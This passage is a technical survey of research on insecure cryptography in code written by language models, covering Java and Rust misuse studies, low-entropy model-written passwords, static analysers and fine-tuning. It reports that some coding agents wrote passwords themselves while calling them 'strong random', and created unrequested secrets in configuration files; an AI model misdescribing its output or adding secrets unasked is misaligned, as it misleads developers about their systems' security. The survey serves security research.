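The Veracode and IOActive columns cover many kinds of code, and only the CIPHER column is limited to cryptography. Comparing one model's Veracode result with another's CIPHER result therefore doesn't show which model is safer.

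But the number of flaws each test checks for can't be the whole explanation. IOActive also scored each program against a particular category of flaw, and its cryptographic programs still failed 70.2% of the time. The choice of prompts and the strictness of the detectors can evidently matter as much.

None of Veracode's four flaw classes covers weak random number generators, and Flood gives no separate figure for them. The following invented function could therefore pass a test that checks only for weak algorithms.

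```python
import hashlib, random

def reset_token(email):
    number = random.getrandbits(128)
    return hashlib.sha256(f"{email}{number}".encode()).hexdigest()
```

The only secret part of the hashed input comes from the Mersenne Twister, and hashing it adds no entropy, even though SHA-256 is a sound algorithm and the token has 64 hexadecimal digits. An analyser with a rule for CWE-338 should flag the call to `random`, but a test that checks only for CWE-327 would count the function as secure.

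## The same question in Java and Rust

Researchers have also tested how well models write cryptographic code in Java and Rust. The Java evidence is more detailed because two teams gave models the same 36 tasks, in 2023 and 2026.

### GPT-4 in 2023

For *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (2024), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues wrote 48 short tasks without security hints and sent each one 30 times to OpenAI's GPT-4. Thirty-six tasks covered cryptography and encrypted connections, and the other 12 covered Google sign-in, fingerprint checks and app integrity.

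Of the 1,440 answers, 1,057 compiled and 946 used the Java function the task called for. The researchers looked for misuse with CryptoGuard, a static analyser for Java, and checked its results by hand because it had found only 49% of the misuses in an earlier benchmark. About 68% of the programs they scored contained at least one misuse. For the 36 cryptographic and connection tasks, 300 of 1,080 answers (28%) were usable and free of detected misuse.

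When the task didn't name a mode, all 89 symmetric encryption programs had a misuse, and 86 of them used ECB. Some of these relied on Java's default, while others named ECB explicitly. In tasks on message authentication codes, 84 of 88 programs had a constant or predictable key. The misuse rate for Java's general cryptographic functions was 62%, close to the 64% that earlier researchers found in open-source Java projects. The comparison is loose because the 62% is a share of whole programs and the 64% is a share of individual uses.

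GPT-4 did best on random numbers, with misuse in about 3% of programs. But the tasks included the purpose of the numbers, such as an IV, a salt or "cryptographic applications", which is a strong hint to use `SecureRandom`. Two programs still used Java's ordinary generator. Mousavi and colleagues excluded them for using the wrong function, so the 3% covers only bad seeds. Counting those two as insecure would raise the figure to 5 of 89, or 5.6%.

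These results are now dated. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and the researchers tested it two years later. None of its 23 compiled programs for app integrity used the function Google recommended at the time, and most used that function's predecessor.

### Llama and GPT-5.5 on the same tasks

*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the 36 cryptographic and connection tasks with two newer models, Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model again answered every task 30 times. A program was valid if it compiled and used the expected Java function. With plain prompts, 58.5% of Llama's valid programs and 36.6% of GPT-5.5's contained a detected misuse.

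The table groups the tasks by purpose, with three tasks in each row.

| Purpose | GPT-4 (2023) | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric encryption, no mode named | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Symmetric encryption in CBC mode | 91% | 47% | 33% |
| Public-key encryption | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Digital signatures | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Hashing | 19% | 11% | 31% |
| Message authentication codes | 95% | 100% | 17% |
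| Deriving a key from a password | 86% | 100% | 81% |
| Storing a key or certificate | 100% | 70% | 79% |
| Random values | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Opening an encrypted connection | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Checking a server's name | 51% | 100% | 61% |
| Checking a certificate | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| All tasks | 65.9% | 58.5% | 36.6% |

The zeros for public-key encryption and signatures are a modest result, because GPT-4's mistake in those tasks was choosing keys that were too short, which a model can avoid by writing 2048 instead of 1024. The scoring used a list of 13 misuses that omits missing authentication, the most common flaw in CIPHER's Python results, so a program that encrypts in CBC mode with a random key and IV passes.

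Four tasks accounted for two-thirds of the flawed programs GPT-5.5 still produced: deriving keys from passwords, storing keys, opening connections and checking server names. In the first two, the usual mistake was a password written into the source code. The prompt probably encouraged this by asking for one complete class "with a main function to test", since a self-contained test needs a password and a constant is the simplest source. A developer who pastes the whole program into an application also copies the constant, but one who takes only the key-derivation method may not.

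Small changes in the wording of the task greatly changed how often GPT-5.5 misused cryptography. When the task asked for two functions to encrypt and decrypt a given string, all 30 programs had a constant or predictable key, and 28 also used ECB. When it asked the model to implement a symmetric algorithm for encryption, or for decryption, none of the 60 programs had a detected misuse. The first wording resembles a beginner's tutorial, which may be why the model's programs also resembled tutorial code.

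The same effect appears in hashing. GPT-5.5 used a broken hash function in 28 of 30 programs when asked to "implement message digest using a hash function", but in none of the 60 programs that had to check whether data had changed. The older GPT-4 made this mistake only twice on the message-digest task. Perhaps the phrase makes the model more likely to choose MD5, since MD stands for "message digest".

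Each figure in the table therefore depends heavily on three particular wordings. Mousavi and colleagues found that rephrasing made little difference to GPT-4, but they only swapped synonyms such as "write" and "develop".

The comparison with GPT-4 is also imperfect. Lu and colleagues told the newer models to import every package they used, and repaired missing imports and exception handling before compiling. This probably helps explain why 94% of GPT-5.5's answers were valid, compared with 81% of GPT-4's. The misuse rate fell from 66% to 37%, a drop large enough that some of it is surely real. Five kinds of misuse disappeared, including short keys, predictable seeds and too few iterations in key derivation.

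Several of the connection tasks called for replacing Java's default certificate or server-name checks with custom ones, although most applications are safer with the defaults. A model that kept the default checks by using one of Java's ready-made web clients could get no credit, because its program lacked the expected function. On one certificate task, only 5 of GPT-5.5's 30 programs were valid, and all five were secure.

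### Adding documentation to the prompt

Lu and colleagues then tested whether retrieval-augmented generation, which adds outside information to the prompt, would help. They collected 2,949 passages, nearly all from official Java documentation and security guides. The collection also had 20 code examples and 13 short notes, each describing a misuse and how to avoid it. For each task, a search program, the retriever, added its five highest-ranked passages to the prompt.

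The researchers compared one retriever that matches words with three that match meaning, which use models from OpenAI, Qwen and Jina. The three meaning-based retrievers lowered Llama's misuse rate by 29.0 to 32.7 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 22.4 to 31.0, bringing GPT-5.5's rate down to about 5.6% at best. The next table shows results for the Qwen retriever, which the researchers used in their further experiments, and for a security instruction without any passages.

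| Added to the prompt | Llama-3.3-70B: misuse | GPT-5.5: misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| A general security instruction | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Five retrieved passages | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| Five passages and an order to ignore them | 38.4% | 18.5% |
| Five passages and a request to save memory and computation | 25.7% | 18.0% |

The instruction to write secure, modern code without outdated algorithms or modes halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate but did little for Llama. The benefit for GPT-5.5 was much larger than that of CIPHER's secure prompts, perhaps because this instruction was broad and the list of misuses was short.

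Llama benefited most from code examples. When it could retrieve only reference documentation or only the developer guide, it produced fewer valid programs than with no help. The text described what secure code should do, but Llama often couldn't turn that description into a program that compiled. GPT-5.5 made much better use of the developer guide.

The 13 notes on misuse worked best for GPT-5.5. With passages from those notes alone, none of its 1,016 valid programs had a detected misuse. But the notes came from Mousavi and colleagues, whose list also supplied the scoring rules, so the model had seen part of what it was scored on. The result shows that GPT-5.5 can avoid mistakes it is told about, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show the model would avoid mistakes missing from the list. The code examples had a similar advantage, since the researchers used CryptoGuard both to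 select them and to score the programs.

About 6% of the answers written with the misuse notes were invalid. Some of these called functions that don't exist, and others avoided the forbidden pattern by switching to Java's ready-made web client, which may have been the better engineering decision. When the Qwen retriever could search the whole collection, all 1,080 answers were valid.

The Qwen retriever seldom found the misuse notes in the full collection. A request for an encryption program resembles an encryption example more than a warning about constant keys. A team that already knows which mistakes it wants to prevent could put the warnings directly into the prompt instead of searching for them.

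Both models did worse when told to ignore the passages, but still far better than with no passages. Llama lost about a third of the benefit and GPT-5.5 about a fifth. Evidently, text in the prompt can influence the code even when the model is told to ignore it. That helps when the text is a good example, but an insecure example might be just as hard to ignore. The researchers didn't test misleading documents.

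When a request to save memory and computation was added, GPT-5.5's misuse rate rose by 3.8 points and Llama's fell by 2.1, although the request had nothing to do with security. The request also went to the retriever, so the models may have seen different passages than they did without it. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, had a misuse rate of 55.4% without any passages, 22.5% with the ordinary passages, and 26.1% with the request added.

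### Rust programs that don't compile

Rust's compiler checks types strictly and rejects many mistakes that other languages allow. In April 2026, researchers published a test of 240 Rust programs for authenticated encryption, half meant to use AES-GCM and half ChaCha20-Poly1305, a widely used alternative. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder each wrote ten programs for every combination of cipher and prompt style. Only 56 programs (23.3%) compiled.

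| Prompt style | Compiled (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 21 |
| Security instructions | 17 |
| List of constraints | 14 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the code | 4 |

Each model produced between 18 and 20 programs that compiled, but the models succeeded with different ciphers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder produced none that compiled for ChaCha20, while Gemini produced 15 for ChaCha20 but only 3 for AES-GCM. One of the study's tables understates these rates because it divides by 60 attempts, although each model made 40 per cipher. GPT-4o did best on AES-GCM with security instructions, where all ten programs compiled, as they also had in an earlier run.

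The researchers attribute 41.3% of the failures to invented functions, mostly for generating nonces. One example is `Nonce::generate()`. The name is plausible and the program did need a new nonce, but the package had no such function. Prompts for step-by-step reasoning made invented functions much more common. By the study's percentages, about 46 of the 56 failures with those prompts involved one, compared with about 30 of the 128 failures with the other prompts.

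But some of these functions may exist. The researchers also list `generate_nonce()` as nonexistent, but one of the programs that compiled calls `ChaCha20Poly1305::generate_nonce`. A missing import or a different version of the package could make a real function appear not to exist. The remaining failures mostly involved mismatched types and missing imports, which a programmer or coding tool can often correct from the compiler's error messages. The 23.3% is therefore the rate for first attempts, by models that were already old in April 2026.

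The researchers examined the 56 compiled programs with CodeQL, a general-purpose analyser, and with a checker they had written to find cryptographic mistakes in Rust. CodeQL reported two problems, both false alarms. It had flagged a nonce that started as 12 zero bytes, although the next line filled it with random bytes.

The new checker flagged 32 programs, or 57%, but all for the same moderate weakness, calling `unwrap()` on the result of a cryptographic operation. If decryption fails, `unwrap()` stops the program instead of letting it handle the error. Someone who can send altered messages could use this to crash a server, but the program still rejects the message and reveals nothing.

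Two of the 56 programs (3.6%, 95% confidence interval 1.0% to 12.1%) had a critical flaw, and CodeQL missed both. One encrypted two messages with the same nonce. The other hard-coded the key `an example very very secret key.`, which looks like a placeholder from documentation. Both programs came from Gemini and used ChaCha20, but the other models had no compiled ChaCha20 programs to compare them with.

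The rate of critical flaws was low partly because each prompt named a method of authenticated encryption, so the models didn't have to choose a cipher or mode, the choice that GPT-4 nearly always got wrong in Java. The checker also found only 14 of 18 known misuses in a separate test, and it missed keys and IVs that reached the encryption call indirectly.

### What carries over to Python

Of the Java results, hard-coded keys and passwords are the most likely to apply to Python, since they don't depend on a library's defaults. The commercial models in CIPHER often wrote them too. In both languages, a request for a complete example can lead the model to hard-code these values.

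Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Lu and colleagues' later experiment gave five small open models pairs of programs that differed only in one cryptographic choice, such as SHA-1 or SHA-256. They recorded the numbers each model computed internally as it read each program, and subtracted those for the insecure version from those for the secure one. They measured how closely these differences pointed in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

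The average similarity was 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the model, for the same correction in different languages, and 0.10 to 0.13 for different corrections in the same language. Replacing a constant salt in Python therefore looked more like replacing one in Java than like any other correction in Python. Teaching a model to avoid a misuse in one language may thus help in another. But similar representations don't imply equal misuse rates. Also, GPT models had written the programs to match across languages, which probably made the programs more alike than ordinary code.

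The researchers tried to identify each correction in one language from its counterparts in the other three. They succeeded in 194 of 200 cases, and all six failures involved the choice between a secure and an ordinary random number generator. They had also changed the random number category to make the languages comparable, because the original mistake in Java was giving a secure generator a predictable seed, which the secure generators in some other languages don't allow.

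The Java results are weak evidence about how models use Python's `random` module. GPT-5.5 used `SecureRandom` in all 90 of its programs that generated random values, but every task mentioned a cryptographic purpose. A request for a password-reset link doesn't mention one, so the model has to infer that the link needs a secure random value.

Results that come from Java's defaults shouldn't carry over directly to Python. PyCryptodome and `cryptography` require the programmer to name a mode, so a model can't get ECB by leaving the mode out, as it can in Java. Java's basic encrypted socket doesn't check the server's name unless the program enables the check, and this omission accounted for nearly all of GPT-5.5's failures on the connection tasks. In Python, the shortest usual code for a connection includes the check.

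```python
context = ssl.create_default_context()
connection = context.wrap_socket(sock, server_hostname="example.com")
```

Python raises an error if the programmer leaves out `server_hostname`, so a model that writes the minimum needed to connect would tend to produce a secure program in Python but an insecure one in Java.

Models can invent functions in any language, but Rust's compiler catches them before the program runs, while Python raises an error only when it reaches the call. The `AESGCM` class in Python's `cryptography` package has a `generate_key` method, so a model might assume that a similar call works elsewhere.

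```python
nonce = AESGCM.generate_nonce()
```

No such method exists. Rust's compiler would reject the equivalent line before the program ran. Python starts the program and raises an error only when it reaches that line, which might be in a backup routine that runs once a month. The program at least fails visibly.

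## Passwords invented by the language model itself

A language model can write the characters of a password itself, in a chat reply or a configuration file, without calling a random number generator. Even a program that builds a password with `random.choice` calls one. The model's password looks like the output of a password manager but has far less entropy.

### Why the characters are uneven

The software running a model picks each token (a word, part of a word or single character) at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. A model-written password is therefore partly random, but the model gives most of the probability to a few characters that seem likely to come next in a password. A password generator that uses a CSPRNG gives each of the 94 printable keyboard characters the same chance, about 1.1%, at every position.

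When some values are likelier than others, the usual measure of entropy is Shannon's formula:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th value. A digit with ten equally likely values has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of entropy, and unequal probabilities lower that figure.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked small open models to pick a digit from 0 to 9, each with equal probability, and recorded the probabilities the models assigned. Qwen3-8B gave one digit 66% and another 31%, or about 1.1 bits of entropy. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the same model gave every digit between 5% and 14%, or nearly 3.3 bits. A second model family showed a similar change. Post-training may therefore cause much of the bias, at least in small models.

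Qwen3 models with four billion or more parameters lacked only a source of randomness. When Gu and colleagues supplied random numbers between 0 and 1, the models correctly converted them into evenly distributed digits.

Larger and newer models have the same problem. In another of the team's tests, models had to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each had one server that they picked only about 0.1% of the time.

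Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for random numbers from 15 statistical distributions. When the models were asked for one number at a time, 1,000 times per distribution, ten of them failed the statistical test on all 15. Asking for all 1,000 numbers in one answer worked somewhat better, and the best model passed on 40% of the distributions. In a long answer, a model can balance its next numbers against those it has already written, but the numbers then depend on one another, which makes them unsuitable for secrets. Gu and colleagues examined one such list in which the values repeated every ten numbers.

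### Fifty passwords from each model

*Vibe Password Generation*, a February 2026 report from the security company Irregular, describes the best-known test of passwords generated by language models. The researchers gave each of three models the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The counts in the table come from the published lists. GPT-5.2 often offered several passwords at once, so the table uses the first in each answer.

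| Model | Different passwords in 50 runs | Times the most common one appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 1 |

The GPT and Gemini passwords were almost all different but closely resembled one another. For example, nearly all of GPT-5.2's began with the same letter. None of Claude's passwords used any character twice, perhaps because repetition looks less random. A CSPRNG drawing 16 characters from a set of 70 would avoid repeats only about 16% of the time.

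Several password-strength meters, including the one in the password manager KeePass, rated a Claude password at around 100 bits. A meter estimates strength from features of a single string, such as its length, types of character and dictionary words, so the rating doesn't reflect that the same model gives the same string to other people.

The exact counts depend on the model version and settings. NDTV reported another Irregular test of Claude in which 50 runs produced 23 different passwords, one of them ten times. Irregular accessed Claude Opus 4.6 through a service that leaves out the standing instructions used in Claude's own apps, so people using those apps may get different results.

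The security company GitGuardian extended the test to 40 models from 11 providers and collected 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique, the lowest share of any model. The share was between 50% and 60% for the open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and the GPT-5 family never repeated a password. The lack of repeats doesn't show that the GPT-5 passwords are hard to guess, because a generator that chose evenly from only a million passwords, which is about 20 bits, would produce a repeat in 200 draws less than 2% of the time.

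The problem was known before 2026. Kaspersky (2025), which sells a password manager, ran model-written passwords through its own strength test and judged 88% of DeepSeek's, 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's too weak. Some passwords had simpler faults, such as missing digits or symbols.

### About 27 bits instead of 105

A password of 16 characters drawn uniformly from 94 has 16 × log₂ 94 ≈ 105 bits of entropy. Irregular estimated 27 bits for a 16-character password from Claude Opus 4.6. It counted how often each character appeared at each position in the 50 passwords, applied Shannon's formula to each position and added the results. The first character had about 2.1 bits.

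One 20-character password from GPT-5.2 had an estimated entropy of about 20 bits, based on the probabilities that OpenAI's interface reports for the five most likely tokens at each step. Most of its characters had less than one bit each, so they were easier to guess than a coin toss, and one character had a probability of 99.7%.

| Password | Length | Entropy in bits | Uniformly random characters with the same entropy |
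|---|---|---|---|
| CSPRNG, 94 possible characters | 16 | 105 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | about 27 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | about 20 | 3 |

The difference between 105 and 27 bits is a factor of about 3 × 10²³ in the number of possibilities.

Both estimates are rough. Fifty passwords are too few to reveal the rarer characters, which pushes the Claude estimate down. Adding up the positions separately pushes it up, because this ignores how each character depends on the ones before it. The GPT-5.2 estimate is based on a single answer, and another answer would have given a different total.

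An average also doesn't show how weak the most common password is. If Claude chose uniformly among 2²⁷ passwords, each would appear about once in 134 million runs. But one appeared in 36% of the runs, which gives it only about 1.5 bits of protection (−log₂ 0.36). A website's limit on login attempts does little to protect a password that common.

For the other passwords, the danger depends on how the website stores them. Irregular's warning that such passwords could be cracked within seconds assumes a stolen database of passwords hashed with a fast function. At 10 billion SHA-256 hashes per second, trying 2²⁷ possibilities would take about a hundredth of a second. If the website used PBKDF2 with 600,000 iterations, it would take about four and a half hours, which is still far too short for a password that a strength meter rates at 100 bits.

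Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Irregular ran its main test at 0.7. At 1.0, the highest value Claude allowed, the most common password still appeared twice in ten runs, compared with all ten at zero. Gu and colleagues set open models as high as 10, but the numbers the models generated still failed the statistical tests, and the models often stopped following the requested format.

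### Coding agents and configuration files

A coding agent can run commands on the developer's computer, so it could generate a strong password with one line of code, but Irregular found that agents often didn't. Claude Code with the older Opus 4.5 usually wrote the password itself. With Opus 4.6 it usually ran `openssl rand`, a command that uses a CSPRNG, but changing "generate a password" to "suggest a password" reversed this. Google's Gemini-CLI behaved similarly. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes used a secure generator and sometimes wrote what it called a "strong random password" without running anything. Irregular gives examples but no rates, so we can't tell from its report which agent is safest.

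In larger tasks, an agent may create a password that the developer didn't ask for and may not know about. Irregular found that some agents generated passwords securely when asked to "set up a secure MariaDB server", a type of database, but might invent the passwords themselves when the request left out "secure" and a later one asked for an administrator account. The result can be a configuration file like this one, with the password replaced here by a description.

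```yaml
environment:
  MYSQL_ROOT_PASSWORD: <16 characters written by the model>
```

The line has two faults: the password is guessable, and it is stored in the project's files. The first is harder for a reviewer to spot because the password looks random and a reviewer can't tell from one file that the model writes similar passwords elsewhere.

Other model-written secrets don't even look random. For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the security company Invicti had various models generate 20,656 web applications, asking for each to be ready for production. Of these, 1,182 (5.7%) used the same readable phrase as a secret. Each model also repeatedly used its own set of secrets, including keys for signing login tokens. Someone who knows such a key can forge a login.

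Invicti attributes the repetition to secrets copied from the training data. That is plausible for common phrases, but a model can also repeat a secret it hasn't memorised, because it will keep producing a continuation that is much more likely than the rest.

### How many reach real projects

GitGuardian searched 34 million passwords published on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026 for ones written by language models. It used the passwords from its own experiment to build statistical models of which characters tend to follow which. With these, it classified about 28,000 of the GitHub passwords (0.08%) as written by language models, and concluded that the problem was not widespread.

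The true number could be higher, because GitGuardian set strict thresholds and left out xAI's models, whose passwords looked too much like weak human ones. It could also be lower, because a detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary password in 1,200 would produce about 28,000 false alarms. The search covered only passwords that were already public, so it can't show how many model-written ones protect private systems.

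Some of the findings are fairly certain to be real. Claude was named as a co-author on 41 of about 8,700 commits (saved sets of changes) containing a password attributed to an Anthropic model. That label is optional, so its absence is weak evidence about who wrote the rest. About 1,800 of the files with a suspected model-written secret were `.env` files, which commonly store passwords and encryption keys for programs.

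According to Sky News' *Are you using an AI-generated password?* (2026), Google and Anthropic declined to comment on Irregular's findings. One expert quoted there called the problem "avoidable, high-impact when it goes wrong". The change in Claude Code between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 suggests that a newer model can be more likely to call a proper generator. These password tests all used models from early 2026 or before, so they don't show how often current agents still invent their own passwords.

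### Letting code choose the password

The remedy is to have the model write or run code that calls `secrets`. Asking it to "use code" is not specific enough. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python to pick a random number, the models called `random.randint`, and separate runs gave the same results, apparently because the test environment fixed the seed. The researchers then told the models to seed the generator differently each time, for example from the current time, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote `random.seed(time.time())`. That varied the numbers enough for the experiment, but seeding from the clock makes a password guessable.

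A better request specifies which module to use and where to save the password: "Write a script that generates the database password with Python's `secrets` module and saves it to `.env` without printing it."

```python
import os, secrets

fd = os.open(".env", os.O_WRONLY | os.O_CREAT | os.O_EXCL, 0o600)
with os.fdopen(fd, "w") as f:
    f.write(f"DB_PASSWORD={secrets.token_urlsafe(24)}\n")
```

The password has 32 characters and 192 bits of entropy. `O_EXCL` makes the script stop with an error if `.env` already exists, so a second run can't overwrite a password that is in use. On Linux and macOS, `0o600` lets only the file's owner read it. The configuration file contains a reference instead of the password.

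```yaml
environment:
  MYSQL_ROOT_PASSWORD: ${DB_PASSWORD:?not set}
```

Docker Compose, the program that reads this configuration, takes the value from `.env` and does not start if the value is missing. The developer also needs to list `.env` in `.gitignore` to keep it out of version control.

The script doesn't print the password because an agent normally sends the output of its commands back to the model. If the script printed the password, even a strong one would pass through the provider's servers and might stay in a log on the developer's machine. When Gemini 3 Pro generated a password for Irregular's researchers, its output included a warning not to use it, for a similar reason. Irregular objected that the warning misrepresented the risk, since the password was also weak. GitGuardian counts the exposure itself as a leak, so a password that a model writes in a chat is both weak and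 leaked. For personal accounts, a password manager avoids both problems.

Irregular advises companies to replace any password that a model may have written. It also recommends that software teams put the rule in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, but rely mainly on technical controls that block or override such passwords. An instruction alone is a weak safeguard, because changing "generate" to "suggest" could alter what an agent did.

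## Catching the idioms and steering models away from them

Developers can automatically check generated code for many of the insecure idioms, because a scanner can search for calls such as those to `random` by name. It cannot find a hard-coded password this way. Researchers have also tried to change the models so that they write fewer of these idioms.

### How Bandit's warning on random works

Bandit's rule B311 is essentially a list of function names. For each function call in a file, Bandit works out the function's full name from the import lines and looks it up in the list. It therefore recognises `pick(alphabet)` as a call to `random.choice` in a file that begins with `from random import choice as pick`. When it finds a match, Bandit warns that standard pseudo-random generators are "not suitable for security/cryptographic purposes" (OpenDev, *bandit.blacklists package*).

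Because it looks only at the name, the rule also flags a harmless simulation:

```python
rolls = [random.randint(1, 6) for _ in range(1000)]
```

Ruff, a popular tool that checks Python code for likely mistakes, has a version of the same rule. Its documentation, Astral's *suspicious-non-cryptographic-random-usage (S311)*, gives the example of replacing a bare `random.randrange(10)` with `secrets.randbelow(10)`, a change that would do more harm than good in a simulation.

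Developers often silence false alarms. Developers of the DAOS storage system silenced Bandit's B311 warning in one file because it contained only test code. That was reasonable, but a comment such as `# nosec B311`, which suppresses the warning on one line, will still suppress it if someone later copies the line into a login page.

Bandit also gives B311 its lowest severity, while a call to `urllib.request.urlopen` gets a medium rating because it might open a local file. A team that runs Bandit with `-ll`, which hides low-severity findings, will not see B311 warnings about reset tokens made with `random`.

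A list of names can also be incomplete. In a copy of Ruff's source code on GitHub, the rule covers nine names, including `random.choice` and `random.randbytes` but not `random.getrandbits`, so Ruff would not flag a 256-bit key generated with `random.getrandbits(256)`. Developers can easily add the missing name once they notice the gap.

Helper functions are a harder problem. Suppose a project has these two files.

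```python
# textutils.py
import random

def pick(alphabet, n):
    return "".join(random.choice(alphabet) for _ in range(n))
```

```python
# accounts.py
from textutils import pick

reset_token = pick("0123456789abcdef", 32)
```

Bandit flags the call in `textutils.py`, where it looks harmless, but flags nothing in `accounts.py`, where the program creates the secret. A reviewer who reads only `textutils.py` may well silence the warning. If `textutils` is an outside package that nobody scans, no warning appears.

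### Following a value through the program

Data-flow analysis can trace a value from one file to another. The analyser starts from a source, such as a call to `random.choice`, and follows the value through assignments, function arguments and return values. It reports a problem only if the value reaches a sink, a place where a predictable value would be dangerous. GitHub's CodeQL works this way for many kinds of flaw. It converts the program into a database and runs queries that search for paths from sources to sinks.

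How well this works for random numbers depends on which sinks a rule checks. Fluid Attacks' *Python Use Of Insecure Randomness*, a rule from a security-testing company, flags a weak random value only if it reaches a cryptographic function. It would flag a salt from `random.randbytes(16)` that a program passes to a key derivation function, but not the dice simulation. But a program usually puts a reset token straight into a database and an email, so the rule would miss a weak one. Precli's *Improper Randomness for Cryptographic hashlib Functions* describes a narrower rule that covers only weak values used with `hashlib`.

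An analyser could treat variable names such as `token` and `password` as sinks, but it would miss a secret called `code` and might flag a harmless variable called `token_colour`. SonarQube, another analyser that OpenSSF lists for this mistake, flags the use of a PRNG only as "security-sensitive" and leaves a reviewer to decide whether the call is wrong.

Knowing what a value represents also helps scanners detect insecure hashing. In one test, GPT-4.1 wrote a registration page that hashed each password with a random salt and a single call to SHA-256. CodeQL reported this as CWE-327, while Bandit, which checks the function's name, accepts SHA-256 for any purpose.

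CodeQL still misses a lot, as it did in Dai and colleagues' sample and in the Rust experiment. The team that tested GPT-4.1's registration page, in a study described below, also had to write its own script to detect weak hashing and two other flaws in Go because CodeQL sometimes missed them. When the team scanned the same programs with Semgrep, the overlap between the two tools' findings averaged 0.67, where 1 means they report exactly the same weaknesses. Running both would therefore find more weaknesses than running either alone, but would also produce more false alarms.

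### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read the whole function and judge what a random number is for, so it might catch these idioms better than a list of names. In *Beyond Rules* (2025), Masood and Vargas Martin compared models with static analysers on Java programs already labelled as using cryptography correctly or misusing it. They used 181 programs from CryptoAPI-Bench and 975 from OWASP on weak ciphers, hashes and random numbers.

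| Checker | CryptoAPI-Bench: misuses found (of 144) | CryptoAPI-Bench: false alarms (of 37) | OWASP: misuses found (of 477) | OWASP: false alarms (of 498) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 141 | 37 | 477 | 498 |
| CryptoGuard | 120 | 19 | 437 | 27 |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 113 | 28 | 259 | 200 |
| Snyk Code | 93 | 30 | 477 | 498 |

Masood and Vargas Martin conclude that GPT-4o-mini surpassed the static analysers on CryptoAPI-Bench. It had the highest F1 score, 87.6%, which combines precision P (the share of its warnings that were right) and recall R (the share of misuses it found):

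F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

But GPT-4o-mini didn't mark any of the correct programs in either collection as correct. A checker that flagged every program in CryptoAPI-Bench would have a precision of 144/181, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 88.6%, slightly better than the model's. The model's high score is therefore weak evidence that it could recognise misuse. On the OWASP programs, about half of which were correct, CryptoGuard was clearly the best tool and classified 93% correctly.

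The researchers attribute the false alarms to the model's habit of recommending good practice even when nothing is wrong, because they counted those recommendations as warnings. The problem was worse with longer programs. Their prompt also had fields for the line and cause of the misuse, which may have encouraged the model to report one.

A smaller test gives better evidence of what models can add. It used 30 programs that other researchers had altered to get past analysers, 29 of which contained a misuse. One wrote the cipher's name as `"AES".replace("A", "D")`, which evaluates to the outdated cipher DES. GPT-4o-mini explained the substitution correctly. CryptoGuard can miss DES when the programmer writes it in lower case, which Java also accepts. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each flagged all 30 programs, including the correct one. Gemini 1.5 Flash found 23 of the 29 misuses but cleared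 the correct program.

These were cheap models from 2024, and the researchers tested all except GPT-4o-mini on only 30 programs from each of the larger collections. A stricter procedure can also help. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) required its GPT-4o judge to quote evidence for every finding. In an audit, 87% of the judge's findings were right, and it caught 85% of the real flaws. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Java results, because GPT-4o is a larger model and most of *CIPHER*'s programs were flawed, which makes high precision easier to reach.

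GPT-4o-mini was also slower, taking 71 minutes to review the OWASP programs, compared with 11 minutes for CryptoGuard and 52 seconds for Snyk Code. A sensible approach would be to have an analyser list every call to `random`, and a model or a person decide only which of those calls produce secrets. The model would still miss any call the analyser left off its list.

### Security prompts and fine-tuning

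Preventing insecure code means nobody has to sort through warnings afterwards. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, May 2026) compared three kinds of prompt with fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's internal numbers by training it further on chosen examples. The researchers have since revised the study.

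The test used ten unfinished web programs in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, each designed around one kind of weakness. Five models completed each program ten times. When the models had no help, 52% to 81% of their Python programs had at least one weakness, depending on the model. CWE-327 made up 14.9% of the Python findings, mostly because models hashed passwords with SHA-256.

The researchers then repeated the tasks with each method. The table shows how much the number of flawed programs fell, averaged over the models.

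| Method | Python | All four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model an insecure answer and telling it to avoid that | 14% | 12% |
| Listing security practices to follow | 60% | 36% |
| Having the model write its own security prompt first | 75% | 46% |
| Fine-tuning on secure examples (four models) | 80% | 65% |

Showing models insecure code was the least effective method, and for some models it increased the number of flawed programs. The researchers suggest that the example may reinforce the pattern it is meant to discourage, which fits the Java experiments with retrieved documents. A developer who wants to keep a model from using `random.choice` for security tokens should probably show it `secrets.choice` instead of the insecure call.

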